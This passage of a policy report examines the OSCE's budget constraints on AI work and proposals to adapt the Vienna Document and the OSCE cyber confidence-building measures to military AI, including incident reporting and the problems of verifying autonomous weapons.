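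Polyansky was pleased that spending on the human rights institutions would stay at its 2026 level. Earlier in November he had said that Russia and the United States both opposed a larger budget, according to *Russia, US Oppose Increasing OSCE’s Budget* (2026) from Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. The two governments have different complaints about the OSCE, but either can block a budget increase.

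### What shortage does to AI work

The 2026 Unified Budget has no programme for AI, and no job in the post table has AI in its title. The table below shows the closest posts in the offices that might be expected to work on AI. All figures come from the March 2026 budget decision.

| Office | Core budget, 2026 | Posts closest to AI |
|---|---|---|
| ODIHR | €15,066,100 | Adviser on Human Rights and New Technologies |
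| High Commissioner on National Minorities | €3,220,400 | None |
| Representative on Freedom of the Media | €1,478,500 | None named for technology |
| Secretariat: transnational threats, including terrorism and cyber | €2,507,500 | Cybersecurity Officer; Adviser on Cybercrime |
| Secretariat: anti-trafficking | €976,000 | None |
| Secretariat: economic and environmental activities | €2,032,300 | None |
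| Mission to Bosnia and Herzegovina | €10,635,800 | Human Rights and Technology Adviser |

Job titles do not capture all of the OSCE's AI work. The media freedom office produced its AI manual without a technology post, and the table leaves out any staff whom donors pay separately. But the two human rights and technology advisers are both seconded, meaning that each is lent by a national government that largely covers the salary. Their expertise may leave when that support ends.

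Money only partly explains why the OSCE has no AI unit. A unit the size of the gender section would take about 0.3 per cent of the core budget, partly because governments second most of that section's staff. The 2026 post table contains new seconded posts, including one on climate and one on children's rights. Managers and governments could have added a similar post for AI if they had treated it as a priority. This would have been harder before 2026 because the states had not approved a new post table since 2021, and generative AI came into wide use almost entirely during that deadlock.

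Outside the core budget, OSCE offices rely on extra-budgetary contributions, which are voluntary payments from governments and others for particular projects. These do not require the consent of all 57 states, so a donor interested in AI can pay for work that Russia or the United States would not support. The Secretariat has five posts with "extrabudgetary" in their titles to handle such money.

The disadvantage is that donors choose the topics. A government worried about online extremism may finance a seminar on it, while nobody offers to pay for updating a manual or checking whether states have followed it. Projects also end when their grants do. Kantaria recommends that the OSCE raise more voluntary money, partly through the Helsinki+50 Fund that Finland launched in 2025, but without letting donors earmark it. An unrestricted fund would suit AI work, which needs continuity as the technology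 changes, but donors may be less willing to give if they cannot choose the topics.

It is unclear how much of the OSCE's AI work depends on donors. A single expert meeting and a three-day school look like project-funded activities, but an office could also have paid for them from its core budget.

The Parliamentary Assembly sets its own budget, so the deadlock did not directly stop its work on AI, but it is also short of money. An Assembly budget document for 2026–2027 rules out further withdrawals from its emergency reserves unless its political leadership explicitly approves them, and calls for a plan to rebuild the reserves.

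### The case for separate institutions

There is a good case for leaving AI with specialists. People who already work on press freedom may be best placed to judge an automated moderation system, and a trafficking expert will notice uses of AI that a general technology office would miss. Separate mandates also protect the work from vetoes. Governments could restrain the work more easily if the OSCE moved all of it into one Secretariat unit under the Chair's political guidance. When the states adopted the 2026 budget, Canada and 13 other countries insisted that the three institutions' ability to operate independently "must be fully preserved".

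The offices also co-operate more than one would expect from the organization chart. The counter-terrorism unit drew on the media freedom office's manual, and ODIHR staff taught at the Secretariat's Winter School. A modest remedy would be a single contact person, a shared list of AI projects and a yearly meeting of the offices involved, none of which would require any office to give up a mandate.

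The institutions control the content of their guidance but depend on the states to fund it. Russia could not veto what ODIHR published, so it blocked the budget of the whole organization, including that of offices to which it had no particular objection.

The OSCE's autonomous institutions are specialized, and none has a mandate for military AI, so the organization has no independent office that can act on the subject while governments disagree. The Secretariat staff who support the Forum for Security Co-operation could organize a discussion of it, but they could not issue guidance to armed forces on their own authority.

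## Could the OSCE host confidence-building on AI?

The most detailed proposal for OSCE work on military AI comes from Nicolò Miotto, who works at the Conflict Prevention Centre in the OSCE Secretariat. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that states should adapt measures they already have.

The Vienna Document is the OSCE's main agreement on military openness. States adopted the first version in 1990 and the current one in November 2011. They exchange data on their armed forces every December, announce large exercises and accept inspections. The document is politically binding and covers land forces and some aircraft, but not navies or AI. Miotto thinks the war in Ukraine makes an update unlikely in the near future. He therefore wants states to adopt AI measures voluntarily and governments outside the OSCE to copy them.

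### What Miotto proposes

Miotto names three main risks of military AI: misperception, unintended escalation and proliferation. In his example, a drone's navigation software fails and the drone strays into a rival's airspace, where it looks like an attack. Software can fail because conditions in the field differ from the training data, or because someone has tampered with that data. Operators may also trust a wrong result. Miotto gives proliferation much less attention in the article, and none of his measures would do much to slow it.

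Miotto concentrates on military hardware because he doubts that states will open their software to rivals. Some researchers have suggested that governments publish "system cards", documents describing what an AI model can do and where it fails. He expects armies to refuse, since a list of weaknesses would help an enemy. He argues that a country may care less about how well a neighbour's drone navigates than about why it is at the border.

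His recommendations draw on three chapters of the Vienna Document:

- **Defence planning (Chapter II).** States already report their plans for equipment and training, their military doctrine and their budgets. They would add AI spending and research, weapons that use AI, and any doctrine for using them. Other states could ask questions, and senior officers could discuss the answers at an existing OSCE seminar on doctrine.
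- **Hazardous incidents (Chapter III).** A state whose forces cause a dangerous incident is supposed to explain it to the others through a contact point. States would do the same when AI was involved. They would also share the location, the type of weapon and what went wrong over the OSCE Communications Network, a computer system that links their capitals.
- **Demonstrations (Chapter IV).** A state that fields a new type of major weapon must show it to the others. It could demonstrate, for example, an armoured vehicle that plans its own route, without revealing the code or the training data.

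The incident measure is the most promising because the existing provision covers hazardous military incidents in general, so applying it to AI needs no new decision that a state could veto. Katia Glod (2025), in *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox*, a review for the European Leadership Network, also thinks states could use it for AI, but reports that no state had ever invoked it. A state's explanation of an incident would also be hard to check, because a neighbour would have only the owner's word that a software fault had sent a drone across the border.

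### Why a numerical threshold for AI would fail

Miotto proposes no numerical thresholds, although the Vienna Document relies on them. A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. A similar rule for AI might require the same notice for any exercise with at least 250 uncrewed vehicles or aircraft that can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

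The first difficulty is timing. Armies need weeks to assemble 250 tanks, so 42 days' notice is realistic. But a software update could let 250 drones strike without human approval overnight, so a government's truthful announcement of an exercise with no autonomous weapons could be out of date by the next morning.

The number would also be a poor measure of the danger. A program at headquarters could choose targets for a whole army without adding a vehicle to the count. But small drones are so cheap and numerous that a minor exercise might pass the threshold.

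Inspection would fail too. In April 2021, Sweden and Estonia worried that Russia was not reducing its forces near Voronezh, and Glod writes that both were able to send people to look. Inspectors can count vehicles in a field, but a remote-controlled drone can look exactly like an autonomous one, so they would have to examine its software to tell the two apart.

*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, from the think tank interface, describes the same problem for cyber weapons. Malicious software can spread around the world within seconds, states have no clear definition of a cyber weapon, and an inspection could expose weaknesses in the host's systems. A government could also allow an inspection and then install a different version of the software after the inspectors left. Miotto adds that experts are unsure whether anyone can reliably test that a military AI system behaves as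 intended.

These problems also affect his proposal to exchange budget figures. According to interface, cyber spending is a poor guide to a state's intentions because the same tools can be used for attack or defence, and on civilian or military networks. Much AI spending is just as ambiguous. Figures on specialist staff and new military units might reveal a trend, but a neighbour could not learn from them what a particular weapon can do.

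States could solve the counting problem by including every large drone, autonomous or not. That would be a useful measure on drones, but it would not address AI. States could also declare which of their weapons can attack without human approval. Nobody could verify the declarations, but other states could demand an explanation from a state caught breaking one.

### The cyber measures as a precedent

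The sixteen cyber measures are the closest precedent, because they also deal with software, which nobody can count. They have no verification system. States adopted eleven in December 2013 and five more in March 2016.

Most of the measures are voluntary exchanges in which states share their views of cyber threats, national strategies and definitions of technical terms. States are also to consult one another when an incident could cause tension. The 2016 set added co-operation on critical infrastructure and software vulnerabilities. A few commitments are more specific. Each state is to name a contact point and report any change within 30 days, and national experts are to meet at least three times a year.

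The contact points are usually technical specialists from a national cyber emergency team and diplomats from the foreign ministry. The Secretariat keeps the directory and tests it twice a year. Contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details in a simple test and 48 hours to work through a fictional cross-border attack in a harder one. States have also agreed on nine message templates for purposes such as reporting an incident or requesting consultations.

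According to the OSCE, 56 of the 57 states had named a contact point by 2023, up from about 60 per cent in 2015. The organization also reports that 98 per cent of states were using the measures in 2022, but that figure includes every state that had implemented at least one of the sixteen.

Evidence of use in real incidents is thin, and the Secretariat does not track it. The examples that interface found come from what governments have said publicly:

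| State | Period | Use of the contact network |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | COVID-19 pandemic | Warned other states about malicious activity against hospitals |
| Germany | Since May 2022 | Shared information on major incidents, including a 2023 attack on a municipal IT provider |
| Kazakhstan | Reported in 2024 | Asked another state for information during an incident |

The network has therefore remained in use since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But none of these examples is known to involve Russia and a Western government clearing up a suspicion, which is where the measures would matter most. The third measure, on consultations, was written for such cases, but no state had used it in a real one. States practised it in exercises in 2024 and 2025, and on that basis interface classes it as "widely implemented", which seems generous.

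Glod writes that the cyber working group is one of very few at the OSCE in which Russia still takes part. But attendance at the yearly meeting of contact points has fallen. The OSCE counted 86 contacts from 51 states in June 2024 and 63 representatives from 41 states in June 2026. Either politics or tight travel budgets could explain the drop.

The 2016 agreement is good evidence that conflict does not rule out new measures. It came two years after Russia annexed Crimea, and the OSCE's *Journal of the 1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council* shows that the meeting that adopted it also had Russian aggression against Ukraine on its agenda. The Russian Foreign Ministry welcomed the decision in its *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2016) as proof that consensus was possible "regardless of political considerations".

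Conditions were easier then than they would be for AI now. The working group dated from 2012 and had finished its first set of measures before the annexation, so negotiators were extending a text that everyone had already accepted. Russia also got much of what it wanted, including voluntary measures and protected channels for sensitive information. At the UN, experts from Russia, the United States and other countries had endorsed confidence-building in cyberspace. In 2017 the OSCE states decided to stop adding cyber measures for the time being, and they have added none since.

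They also gave up on a common glossary. Serbia led the collection of more than 2,000 national terms, but the project no longer aims to agree on definitions. According to interface, political disagreements are often built into the terms. States negotiating an AI text would have the same problem defining "autonomous" and "human control".

### How the Vienna Document has fared

Russia last provided its yearly military data in December 2021, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). Glod dates the halt to early 2022, when Russia suspended verification visits (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's risk-reduction procedure to demand an explanation of Russian troop movements, but Russia did not take part. The State Department also faults Belarus for not giving accurate and timely notice of the Russian forces gathering on its territory.

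Russia blames other states for its refusal to send data. In January 2023 it cited the Czech Republic's decision to stop applying the document to Russia and Ukraine's refusal to join that year's exchange, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023). In June 2025 V. V. Kravchenko of the Russian delegation gave the Forum for Security Co-operation a long list of late or missing notifications from Western states. He complained that France, Germany and Estonia had not invited Russian observers to military activities.

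Some of these complaints may well be accurate, but Russia had ignored Ukraine's request before the invasion, and the Czech suspension came after it. Kravchenko's other reason is a bigger obstacle to AI measures. He said Western states had passed information about Russian sites to a "third party", which used it for attacks, and that they might do the same with Vienna Document data. A government that believes this is unlikely to describe its AI weapons to the same states.

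Other states besides Russia have stopped reporting. The State Department lists Armenia, which last sent data in 2019, Kyrgyzstan (2014) and Uzbekistan (2003). But most states still take part. Glod counts 52 that submitted data on time in 2023, and Turkmenistan has since returned to the exchange and accepted inspections.

In March 2026 the U.S. Mission to the OSCE (2026) told the Forum that it supported "modernizing the Vienna Document" and praised arms control that is "verifiable and enforceable". Measures on AI software would be neither verifiable nor enforceable. Two months later, the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026) noted that new weapons had changed how armies fight in Ukraine, but added that conventional forces remained central and that the document still served its purpose for them. An American proposal might therefore begin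 with drones or lower thresholds for exercises, and AI might come later or not at all.

### What came of the opening in 2026

Switzerland's year as OSCE chair, which included the Geneva conference and the Prague forum, was the best opportunity so far to put AI on the organization's agenda, and Britain supported the effort. The OSCE reported that Leila Rais of the Swiss mission, speaking at the June meeting of cyber contact points, called the cyber measures "useful practical tools" and said that states also needed to anticipate technological change.

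No draft decision on AI is publicly known to have resulted from this. The published results of Switzerland's year as chair are recommendations, meetings and statements.

The AI panel in Geneva also differed from Miotto in focusing on early warning rather than weapons. Onori likewise sees AI as a possible tool for confidence-building. Software that spots signs of rising tension could help diplomats, but it would not show them what a neighbour's autonomous weapons can do, and states would still need to trust the data and the people running the software.

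### Objections and replies

Miotto acknowledges that the lack of trust is an obstacle, because states can negotiate confidence-building measures only if they have some confidence in one another and a shared idea of the problem. Cold War experience suggests that they do not need much trust. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, because they feared a war that neither wanted. Such measures help when both sides want to avoid an accident, but Glod is clear that the Vienna Document cannot stop a state determined to invade.

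Miotto's fallback is to start with like-minded governments. That is feasible, but governments such as Finland's and Sweden's are already unlikely to mistake each other's drones for an attack. The main benefit would be that they could test the reporting forms and have them ready if relations with Russia improved.

Russia's record at the UN is discouraging. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* describes Russia's approach to regulating military AI as generally unilateral. Russia has also complained about "narrow and non-inclusive groups of states" putting forward principles. Glod suggests finding out whether it would raise the same objection at the OSCE, where it has a seat and a veto. It might not, since it accepted the cyber measures there. But Russia has long preferred to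 discuss autonomous weapons in the UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva, and could object that the OSCE was duplicating them.

China is a leading developer of military AI and does not take part in the OSCE. Its absence would be a serious flaw in an agreement to limit AI weapons, because the United States would be reluctant to accept limits that did not bind China. China's absence matters less for incident reports. If a Russian drone crosses into Estonia, the governments that need to talk are all in the OSCE. The Vienna Document was also useful, though it has never covered China.

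The document's limited geographic scope is a more awkward problem. Its rules apply to forces in Europe and Central Asia, but not in North America or in Russia east of the Urals, so the United States would have to report only on AI weapons it kept in Europe. Glod recommends adding AI to the Global Exchange of Military Information, a separate OSCE exchange that covers a wider area, but Russia has stopped contributing to that one too.

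Private companies develop much of the technology but have no seat at the OSCE. Armies decide which weapons to deploy, so governments could report on those without the companies' help. But they would need that help to explain why a system failed, particularly if the supplier had updated the software. The cyber measures encourage partnerships with business, but interface found that company representatives rarely join the working group's meetings.

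Other forums already deal with military AI. The UN has the widest membership, and Glod recommends that the OSCE contribute to the work there. The REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, can move faster because states choose whether to endorse the results. But the hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, in 2023, and China declined to endorse the main document of the second. Direct talks suit the United States and China best. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Miotto leaves this subject out because the Vienna Document does not cover it.

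Speaking about the OSCE as a whole, experts generally told Glod that large changes to its tools, or entirely new ones, were unlikely to be feasible in the current climate. She is somewhat more hopeful about AI, because states seem more willing to discuss its military use than offensive cyber operations or biological weapons. She thinks the OSCE could be one of the places where states develop norms, though the work would be "long and difficult".

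The OSCE's best claim to a role is in dealing with incidents between Russia and its European neighbours. A US–China agreement would not cover them, and Russia has not taken part in REAIM. The UN could address them, but the OSCE already has contact points and a communications network for explaining military incidents in the region. Governments would not need a new agreement to add a line to their incident reports stating whether AI was involved.
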